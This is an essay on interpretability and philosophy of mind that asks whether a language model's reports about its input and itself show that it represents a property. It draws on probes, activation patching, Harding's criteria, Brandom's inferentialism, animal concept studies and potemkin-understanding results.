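# Whether a model's report of a property shows that it represents the property, and how to test the difference

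## Reporting, distinguishing and representing a property

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Run repeatedly, it generates answers to questions about its input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a square on a game board is occupied, and about itself, such as how it just added two numbers. A *report* is an output in which a model states that its input or the model itself has some property. Many reports are correct, but it is harder to know what a correct report shows, because the same report is consistent with at least three different claims about the model.

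One claim is that the model *distinguishes* the property, which means it responds reliably in one way when the property is present and in another when it is absent. A stronger claim is that the model *represents* the property. This requires an internal state that carries information about the property, is used for the task because of that information, and can be wrong. A third claim is that the model can describe its own state, so that the words "I went by the verb" come from whatever in the network settled the answer. Litmus paper distinguishes acid from alkali without representing either, because nothing in the paper uses the colour. Most English speakers put adjectives in the right order but could not state the rule, which shows that a system can represent a property without being able to describe how it does so.

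### Reports about the input and self-reports

When a model says "This sentence is ungrammatical", it is reporting on its input, and a linguist can check the report by looking at the sentence. When it says "I carried the one" after adding two numbers, it is making a *self-report*, a report about its own states, processes or dispositions. Checking that report requires finding out what the network did, because checking the sum doesn't show whether the model carried the one.

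*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) points out that asking a model whether a sentence sounds right tests both whether the model represents the grammatical rule and whether it can report the result of applying that rule to the sentence. The second is easy to overlook because linguists ask speakers the same question and take the answer as evidence about the grammar in the speaker's head.

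In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences, and separately asked the model about them in eight differently worded prompts. Both methods gave high accuracy but agreed only weakly with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers were therefore poor evidence of its own probabilities, even though they were good evidence about the sentences. The answers also predicted the model's own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues therefore found no sign of *privileged access*, meaning information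 about a model's states that the model has and an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

A self-report can also be true for the wrong reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model may output it only because it learned the phrase in training. A self-report is *grounded* if a change in the internal state it describes would change the report.

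### Three systems that output "red"

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true when others are false. A toy maker has a thousand photographs of wooden blocks, each with a serial number in the corner. Three systems label each photograph "red" or "not red", and each gets 980 right. The colour system measures the block's hue and misclassifies 20 photographs taken in bad light. The shape system measures how round the block is, which works because the toy maker paints balls red and cubes other colours, with 20 exceptions. The list system reads the serial number and looks up a stored answer, but 20 of its entries contain typing errors.

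The scores are identical. The mistakes fall on different photographs, which is a clue for anyone who looks past the score, but new photographs do much better:

| New input | Colour system | Shape system | List system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red ball with an unused number | red | red | no entry |
| A red cube with an unused number | red | not red | no entry |
| An old photograph of a red ball, recoloured blue, number unchanged | not red | red | red |

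The red cube alone separates all three. Biologists have long used the same method on animals. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs just as they hunt worms, although the cut-outs shared only the worms' general shape and movement. This suggests that the frog's prey detection uses only those features, but the paper adds that the inference fails if the frog relies on some other mechanism when it meets anything so unnatural. The same problem could arise with any strange input given to a language model.

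Testing on new inputs also has a limit. A large enough table can reproduce any finite function, so somebody could extend the list to cover every test photograph yet devised. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. Her arrival would not show whether she used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in her town.

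Networks can differ internally in ways that no input would reveal. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks that compute the same function, one whose units feed back into each other and one whose units form a simple forward chain. Recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other in about 17 trials, and recording from all four units does so in about four. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse on paper, the hidden activity can change continuously while the output stays the same. Internal differences also remained after training in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), where 16 of 20 pairs of networks with different training histories came to match in accuracy but still differed in their internal layers. The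 two members of a pair disagreed on about 3% of individual cases.

Looking inside the systems helps. The colour system contains a number for hue. If an engineer overwrites it with the value for blue while the photograph shows a red ball, the output changes to "not red". Suppose that the shape system also records hue at an early stage but never passes it on. The engineer could read the colour off that number almost perfectly, but overwriting it would not change the output. The shape system's roundness number is more misleading because it passes both checks. It predicts colour 98% of the time across the thousand photographs, and overwriting it changes the output. An engineer who tested only those photographs would wrongly conclude that the shape system represents red. A red cube would reveal the mistake, which is why experiments on real models need new inputs as well as interventions.

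### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Real language models do not have a number labelled "hue". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains how these models work for readers without a technical background. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. Each layer has a part called attention, which brings in information only from the same and earlier positions in the text, and a part that works on each position separately.

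Each layer adds its result to what is already there. If x₀ is a token's starting vector and f₁, f₂ and so on are the contributions of the layers, then the state after layer n is

xₙ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

This running total is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Earlier layers write to it and later layers read from it. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones, and what one layer writes stays there unless another layer removes it. This makes it a natural place to look for information and to alter that information.

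After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It adds one token to the text and runs the whole computation again. When a model answers "How did you get that sum?", the sum is already part of the text, so the model may draw on it for its self-report, as any reader could.

### Reading and changing activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. To find out whether a layer carries information about the language of a text, they record the layer's activations for many English and French sentences, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the property is *decodable* from that layer.

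A powerful probe can compute a property itself instead of finding it already represented in the model. Baker and colleagues note that the signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but that this information becomes usable only after heavy further processing. Researchers therefore mostly keep probes simple. A probe can also detect the wrong property. Yetman recounts a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes separated true statements from false ones using the activations of a Llama model. On negated versions of the same statements, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so they had probably found something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements. Even a probe that detects the right property doesn't show that the model uses it.

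To test whether a model represents a property, researchers need an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a deliberately oversimplified example in which one number in an activation is 1 when a square on a board is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. Researchers could then give the model a game in which the square is black, change the 1 to −1, and see whether the output becomes what it should be for a white square.

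*Ablation*, the least precise intervention, removes a component or a piece of information, usually by overwriting activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If performance drops, something that was removed mattered, but it may be hard to tell what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry information about the landmark, the text's language and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. An ablation can disturb all of these together.

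*Activation patching* is more selective, because it replaces activations from one run with those from another. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", and repeats that run with the activation at one layer and position replaced by the saved one from the same place. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. The choice of prompts determines which difference the experiment tests. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates where the model represents the language, and patching from a sentence that asks for the country locates the activations that determine whether the model answers with a city or a country.

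What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests what is necessary to maintain it. If a component works only when two others are both intact, repairing one of them has no effect, but damaging either one breaks it. If either of the two is enough by itself, damaging one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup components, which become active when researchers disable the usual one, and cite earlier work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A weak result from an intervention is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part.

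Patching one site at a time also misses effects that depend on two sites changing together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case in which the output is a polynomial of degree three or less. With two sites, x and y, the polynomial can have ten terms. On the simplest kind of connection, single-site patching cannot detect the three terms that combine the sites (xy, x²y and xy²), which are 30% of the total. With five sites, it cannot detect 71.4% of the possible terms.

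An *injection* adds a vector to a model's activations instead of swapping them. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a *concept vector*, a direction in activation space associated with "all caps". Researchers can add this vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer and strength while the model runs. This puts a known state into the network, so they can ask the model about that state and compare its answer with what they injected.

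### Harding's three criteria

These tools need a standard to work towards. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers one. Take a system performing a task, and the pattern of activations that some part of it produces across the inputs to that task. The pattern represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
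- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

Harding takes her criteria from philosophy and makes each one measurable with probes and interventions. Her main example is Nicholas Shea's "varitel semantics". For Shea, a component represents something when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a task function, meaning a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Harding intends the criteria to suit other theories too. These include teleosemantic theories, such as those of Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, which tie what a state represents to its function, and conceptual-role theories, which tie it to the state's role among the system's other states. Because these theories would fill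 in the details differently, she presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions, though she allows that experimenters could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in practice.

The possibility of error is the least obvious of the three. Carrying information is not enough to explain how a response can be mistaken. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds identically to faces and to objects that look like faces, such as electrical outlets. The response carries accurate information about "a face or something like one", so responding to an outlet counts as a mistake only given a task such as recognising people. Misrepresenting a property also differs from failing to represent it. Harding supposes that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical,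 and that a researcher blames the model for taking "waltzes" to be a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT represents parts of speech and has this one wrong. If its activations carried no information about parts of speech, it could not misrepresent them.

The roundness number in the shape system is a hard case for the criteria. On the toy maker's photographs, it carries information about colour, the system uses it, and it goes wrong on the exceptions. As a safeguard, Harding requires an intervention on one property to leave the information about others roughly unchanged, but nobody can change "red" in that number without changing "round". When two properties are this entangled, she accepts that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. That seems right for the thousand photographs, but the red cube then shows that the number represents roundness.

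Yetman agrees with most of this but would drop the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, and Yetman replies that neither does so alone. A map of Toronto that is right only about the highways works well for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map misleads a driver who reads it upside down. These examples show that a wrong answer need not come from a wrong internal state. They are a weaker objection to the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible, and a map that is wrong about most of Toronto meets that requirement.

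## A parrot that says "red", and what having a concept adds

The toy maker's colour system contains a number for hue and uses it to label photographs, so by Harding's criteria it represents a colour. Few people would say it has the concept of red, because it can only print the label. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed to have a concept. Their answers were meant for people and animals, but each suggests a test for a language model, which can do much more with the word "red" than print it.

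### Sellars and Brandom on reliable responses

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that observing something takes more than responding to it reliably. Robert Brandom reconstructs the argument in *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes*, using a parrot that has learned to make the noise "That's red" when it sees something red. Suppose it does so exactly when a human observer would say the same words. The parrot and the observer then both reliably distinguish red things from others, which Brandom calls having a reliable differential responsive disposition. He accepts that nobody could learn about the world by observation without such dispositions, but even litmus paper has one.

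Unlike the parrot, the observer applies a concept. For Sellars, grasping a concept means mastering the use of a word, and a noise counts as the use of a word only if it is a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". An observer who says "That's red" commits herself to a claim. She can use it as a reason for concluding that the thing is coloured, and other people can ask for her reasons for making it. She treats the claim as following from "That's scarlet" and as ruling out "That's green". She need not be able to list these connections, as long as she can tell in practice what follows from what. The parrot does none of this, so it isn't using a concept, however reliable its noise is. Bystanders can still draw conclusions from the noise, as they can from a thermometer.

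People don't reason their way to "That's red" either; they look and say it. Brandom agrees, but his claim is about what the report means, whatever prompts it. He argues that a report has content only because it can serve as a premise or a conclusion, so no language could consist of observation reports alone.

Brandom applies this even to reports of one's own current mental states. Imagine a model that outputs "I am unsure" exactly when some internal measure of uncertainty is high. This self-report is grounded, since lowering the measure would remove it. On Brandom's account, it would still be like the parrot's noise unless the model also treated being unsure as, for instance, a reason to check its answer. A model might also reason faultlessly about uncertainty while its own "I am unsure" had no connection with the internal measure, so grounding and the ability to reason with a concept need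 separate evidence.

Brandom's account of one kind of self-report is more doubtful. Sellars describes a tie shop whose new electric lights make blue ties look green. John, who works there, learns to say that a tie "looks green" when he doesn't want to commit himself to its being green. Brandom concludes that "looks" statements are not reports. In *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, deVries and Coates point out that such statements can be false and can support conclusions ("it looks scarlet, therefore it looks red"). They take John to be reporting his own experience, which requires the concept of an experience as well as the concept of green. Their reading fits ordinary speech better, and it makes a self-report more demanding than a report about a tie.

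### Recombination, transfer and correcting mistakes

Gareth Evans proposed a different requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his *generality constraint*, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a child who can think that the ball is red and that the cube is green must also be able to think that the ball is green. Evans made an exception for predicates that don't suit their subject. The constraint assumes that thoughts have reusable parts. If a creature can respond to red balls but cannot connect red with anything else it thinks about, nothing in it corresponds to "red" alone. Recombining words is much less demanding than recombining thoughts, since a program can produce every combination by filling the blanks in "The … is …" from two lists.

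Many animal researchers require less. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported that pigeons could sort new photographs by whether they showed trees, and experimenters have since treated such transfer to new cases as a sign of a concept. Allen and Hauser objected in 1991 that someone could learn to pick out distributors from other engine parts by their shape without having a concept of a distributor. Allen later proposed a stricter standard, under which an animal must also detect some of its own sorting mistakes and sort better as a result. The toy maker's shape system would pass a transfer test on any new set of red balls and blue cubes, but it could not detect that it had mislabelled a red cube.

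### Same and different in crows, amazons and Alex

Erik Nelson, in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, argues that some animals have concepts by Sellars's own standard. He relies on a 2021 study in which Smirnova and colleagues trained crows and amazon parrots to choose which of two cards matched a sample card in colour, shape or number. With new cards, the birds chose correctly on 79% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They then matched cards by size 82% of the time, without any training on size.

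Nelson doesn't count this as evidence of concepts. Sellars allowed that animals have inner maps, whose signs are structured like the things they stand for, as larger circles on a road map stand for larger cities. A bird with such a map could look for whatever feature the sample shares with only one of the other cards.

In the second task, the correct card shares no feature with the sample. For example, the sample might show a blue cross and a green square, while one choice shows a yellow triangle and a red circle and the other shows a yellow triangle and a red triangle. The card with the circle is correct because its two shapes differ from each other, as the sample's do. Without training on such relations, the birds chose correctly 73% of the time, almost as often as on ordinary matching trials in the same sessions (75%). Nelson argues that no inner map could contain this information. Two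 things can differ only in some respect, such as colour or shape, so "different" applies to features rather than to objects. A map might put two signs far apart to mean "different", but then it could no longer use the space between signs to represent distance.

This is stronger evidence against one kind of map than for a concept. A bird might register how varied the shapes on each card are and match cards on that quantity, just as it matches them on size. That would not require any idea of a relation between relations. Researchers have given a similar equality task to neural networks, whose internal workings they could inspect.

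In *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, Nelson (2020) responds to Brandom's hypothetical parrot with the case of Alex, an African grey whom Irene Pepperberg studied for thirty years. Alex learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six. He could name the colour and then the shape of the same object, but Nelson concedes that this would not impress Brandom, because neither answer follows from the other.

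Counting is more promising. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that nobody given a deck of cards can answer "How many?" without knowing whether to count cards or packs. A number therefore applies to things as instances of some concept. Alex labelled sets of up to six objects with 78.9% accuracy, and he could count one kind of object on a tray of two kinds, with 70% accuracy in the first trials. Nelson concludes that Alex must have connected the number with a category, the kind of link Brandom requires.

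One such link may not be enough. Some children answer "How many marbles?" correctly but fail when someone asks them for a certain number of marbles. Pepperberg tested Alex for this by reversing the question. She showed him a mixed tray and asked which colour came in a given number. He was right 87.9% of the time and made no mistakes in his first ten trials. When no set on the tray had that number, he began to answer "none", though nobody had taught him to use the word that way.

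Brandom could still reply that the tray and the question together form one complicated stimulus, to which Alex had learned a complicated response. The untaught "none" is harder to explain this way. But these tests don't show whether Alex treated red as excluding green, which is the inference at issue in Brandom's example.

Experiments on chimpanzees by Krachun and colleagues, which Nelson describes, provide evidence about mistakes. Lenses made large grapes look small and small grapes look large. Chimpanzees who had seen how the lenses worked chose the grape that was really larger, even after the experimenters had moved the containers out of sight. All of them passed, while only five of fourteen had passed an earlier version without the demonstration. They distinguished being large from looking large, as John distinguishes being green from looking green, but they did so without words.

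### From animals to networks

Each of these approaches yields a test for a language model, though none of the tests is decisive:

| Evidence required | Test for a model | Why a pass could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (Brandom) | See whether it treats "red" as implying "coloured" and excluding "green" in a task that isn't about colour words | It may have learned each inference as a separate sentence |
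| Recombination (Evans) | Teach it two invented properties, each with its own object, then swap them and test what it concludes | It may combine the words by their grammar alone |
| Transfer | Give it examples that share only the property with those it has seen | It may use a property that still correlates with the intended one |
| Error correction (Allen) | Provide evidence against its own label, without pointing out the conflict, and see whether later labels improve | It may revise any answer that the user returns to |
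| Relations (Nelson) | Have it match pairs by whether their members are the same or different | It may compare only how varied the pairs are |

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made an early attempt to add internal evidence to such tests. They started from Jerry Fodor's theory, in which concepts are parts of thoughts, combine with each other and cause behaviour. They tested five image networks on pictures from 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean outlines.

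The networks did well on three of the four tests:

- **Labels follow the right features.** On images that differed in a single feature, accuracy was about 98%. When nearly every training image of a class had the same colour, pretrained networks fell to about 75% on images without that link, where guessing would give 5.6%.
- **A feature looks the same in different classes.** Probes trained to read a feature from some classes also worked on classes they had not seen. Accuracy was about 75% when each feature came from a single class in training, and higher when it came from several.
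- **One feature can go while the others stay.** After an ablation of layout, probes could mostly still read shape and outline. This is the closest of the four to Evans's constraint, since a concept that can recombine must be separable from its neighbours.

All five networks failed the remaining test, which checked whether the layout information caused the label. With layout removed, a network should no longer have been able to tell apart two classes that differed only in layout, but it still did so far more often than chance. The layout information that the probes found was therefore at most part of what determined the label. Lovering and Pavlick are cautious about why the networks failed, because their method removed only what a linear probe could find. They reported results after a single round of removal, and further rounds damaged every feature at once. With a better removal method, the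 networks might have passed.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

Unlike image networks, language models can define almost any concept, so experimenters can compare what a model states about a concept with what it does. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for seven models and 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then correctly judged that its words did not rhyme.

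Mancoridis and colleagues explain formally why this matters for exams. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each valid definition or example and 0 to each invalid one, and f* is the correct interpretation. Humans misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get haikus wrong predictably. A small set of questions can therefore be a *keystone*, which means that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model's possible interpretations may include some that no human has, so a model could match f* on the whole keystone and depart from it elsewhere. They call such a departure a *potemkin*, after the sham villages.

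They used definitions as the keystone, and the models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For the concepts a model had defined correctly, the overall potemkin rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for generating them and 0.40 for editing them. The classification rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of examples. The study doubles this error rate so that 1 means chance performance, because guessing gets half of these questions right. The rates for generating and editing are ordinary error rates.

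*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling but halves all three columns, so it understates the generation and editing errors by half. Its other objections are stronger. Students memorise definitions without being able to apply them, so a definition may not be a keystone even for humans, and the study has no human baseline that would settle this. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this objection. They also tried requiring several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, and models that met this requirement did only modestly better on later questions. But without human scores, their claim that no human would combine right and wrong answers in this way remains an assumption.

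Another experiment checked whether models contradicted themselves, so it needed no human standard. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was an example. Once the doubled scores are halved, models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, but about 2% or less for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length. The study attributes potemkins to conflicting ideas of the same concept. That explanation fits GPT-4o much better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely contradicted itself but failed 52% of the editing tasks.

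These models are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) ran a similar test on newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each model also had to write the rule as a program, classify further pairs, create a pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input. These three models solved 84–89% of the 400 standard puzzles. Each of the five models tested passed all five additional tasks on only 21–58% of the standard puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new ones.

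Some of that drop occurs because passing five tasks is harder than passing one, and some because the model is unreliable even when a task is repeated. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had once passed completely, setting it five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while setting it a single task five times did so in 20.2%. Without the task of creating a pair, the difference almost disappeared (15.0% against 14.4%). When a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time, which Beger and colleagues take as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program and a wrong answer disagree almost by definition, so the low figure doesn't show how often such contradictions occur.

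The size of the gap also depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model recognised what characters in short stories knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but answered only 27.5% of questions that required applying this to the characters' behaviour. On a second set of stories the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points, and on a third a Qwen model did better at one kind of application than at recognition. In mathematics, *CORE* (2025) finds that models that have just failed an exercise can usually still recite the definition of the concept behind it. These results are evidence against treating a correct definition as proof that a model has the concept. They don't show that the models lack the concepts entirely, since the models apply most of them correctly more often than not.

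### Whether a language model passes Brandom's test too easily

A current language model will readily answer that a scarlet car is coloured and that it cannot also be green all over. If Brandom's test consisted of such questions, models would have passed it years ago. But a parrot with a better memory could learn "Scarlet things are red" as a longer noise to make when it hears certain other noises. Verbal inferences are also outputs, so we still have to ask whether the speaker has the concept, as we did when the parrot said "red".

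Brandom asks for practical mastery, which is harder to fake than a recited rule. If a story mentions that the suspect drives a scarlet car and later that the getaway car was green, a reader with both concepts will notice the conflict without being asked about colours. The potemkin results are failures of practical mastery, but they needn't mean that the model lacks the concept entirely, because Brandom, as Nelson notes, denies that having concepts is all or nothing. A model that defines slant rhyme correctly but misclassifies a quarter of the examples may have part of the concept.

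Brandom also requires a connection with the world. He holds that inference is "empty" without what Sellars called language-entry moves, such as saying "red" on seeing something red. A model that has processed only text makes no such moves. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) uses Brandom's distinction between strong inferentialism, which counts these moves as part of a word's role, and hyper-inferentialism, which counts only inferences from sentence to sentence. Text-only models could at best meet the hyper-inferentialist standard, which Brandom rejects, but the paper suggests that models that also process images could meet the strong one. Such a model responds to red things, as the parrot does, and also makes the inferences that the parrot doesn't.

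The remaining obstacle is commitment, which requires a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that models never make claims in Brandom's sense, because people cannot hold them to account. No behaviour, including a reliable self-report, can establish that a model occupies such a position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system one.

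But on this view, nothing a system does could show that it has a concept. Nelson raises the problem of "normative zombies", who would behave exactly as people do although nothing they did counted as a commitment. Nobody could then know that their neighbours were not zombies. Fenoglio can answer that neighbours visibly hold one another responsible, whereas nobody fines or sues a chatbot. That difference is real, but it lies in how people treat the system. People could treat two identical copies of a model differently, so the difference cannot help to decide what either copy represents.

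Combining Brandom's web of inferences with an intervention can help answer that question. Suppose a model reads about a red car, and researchers replace its internal state for "red" with the one for "green" without changing the text. If that single state supports the whole web, the model should now answer that the car is the colour of grass and cannot be scarlet, but still answer that it is coloured. If only its answer to "What colour is the car?" changes, its other conclusions depend on something other than that state, and its use of "red" is closer to the parrot's than its conversation suggests.

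## Whether a language model uses the grammatical information found in it

Grammar suits such interventions because it is clear what a model should do with the information. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb must be singular to agree with "skater", even though the plural "officers" is closer. A model that reliably chooses "is" in such sentences distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones, but may not represent their number.

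Between 2019 and 2021, researchers developed several ways to test for such representations, mostly on BERT, a model from 2018 that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Researchers still use versions of these methods on much larger models and run into the same problems.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

To look for part of speech in BERT, a researcher trains a probe on BERT's activations for words that linguists have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on. The probe gives a probability for each label. Its *loss* on a word is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, and training reduces the average loss. The researcher then judges the probe by its average loss on new sentences.

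Harding uses this loss to measure her first criterion, information. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about a word's label before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z|h) for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the activations carry about the label is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h).

A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(Z|h), so H(Z) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the label.

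Using a probe to find grammatical information in a model's activations is less impressive than it sounds, because activations preserve almost everything about the input and a powerful probe can work out the property itself. The probe may not even need grammar to do so. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is a verb.

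### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as on their materials. To measure what a probe can do by itself, they give it a *control task*. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary, and then relabels the whole corpus accordingly. If "walk" happens to get "noun", it counts as a noun everywhere, even in "They walk home". Knowing grammar is no help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The *selectivity* of a probe is then

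selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Here are two probes with invented scores:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 71% | 25 points |
| With hidden layers | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

The second probe's 97% accuracy is weak evidence about the activations because the probe is so good at memorising. The linear probe's 96% is better evidence. Hewitt and Liang found this pattern for part of speech, where simple probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers and about as accurate. On the harder task of finding which words depend on each other, probes with hidden layers were more accurate. Redesigning them made them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often did not help.

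Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The ideal probe for a control task therefore just memorises each word's label and guesses the most frequent label for any word it hasn't seen. So a control task would not detect a probe that memorises badly but is good at working out parts of speech from context.

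The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By that measure it looked like the least selective of the methods compared, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. This doubt is reasonable, because activations carry the word's identity, which determines its random label. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalises a probe for needing a lot of data or a complicated rule, and it depends less on how the researcher configures the probe.

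Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which states lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than their shuffled-label counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

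A selective probe can still read something that only correlates with the property, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that the activations genuinely encode the property. For example, most words nearly always belong to one part of speech, so a probe can usually give the right label if it can tell which word it is reading. To address this, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead predict BERT's activations from a list of features and measure how much worse the prediction becomes when they leave some out. The list included a vector for each word, which is the same in every sentence, and grammatical features such as part of speech and depth in the sentence's structure. Leaving out the word vectors worsened the prediction more, but leaving out the grammatical features also worsened it, so BERT's activations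 carry grammatical information beyond the identity of the word. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, this is still a correlation, and it doesn't show that BERT uses the information.

### Removing part of speech from BERT

A model can encode information it does not need, just as the toy maker's shape system records hue but never passes it on. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models encoded linguistic properties they did not need for their task.

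Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore tested use directly, by making BERT "forget" a property and observing what happened to its predictions. For part of speech, the method works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict part of speech from the activations.
2. Remove the part of each activation that the probe reads. If the probe reads a single direction w, of length 1, the activation h becomes h − (w · h)w.
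3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove what it reads, and continue until linear probes can no longer find the property.
4. Put the altered activations back into BERT and compare its predictions of hidden words with the original ones.
5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of random directions.

As an example of the second step, suppose an activation has only two numbers, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then w · h = 3, and the altered activation is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The probe's output is now 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, and the same step makes it 0 for every other word. The part of the activation at right angles to w is unchanged.

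The random directions matter because removing many directions from an activation can do damage whatever information they contain. Only damage beyond what removing random directions causes is evidence that BERT was using part of speech.

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered for predicting words. Some information was easy to decode but contributed little to the predictions. They also used the method to reconsider earlier probe-based claims about which layers of BERT handle which parts of grammar.

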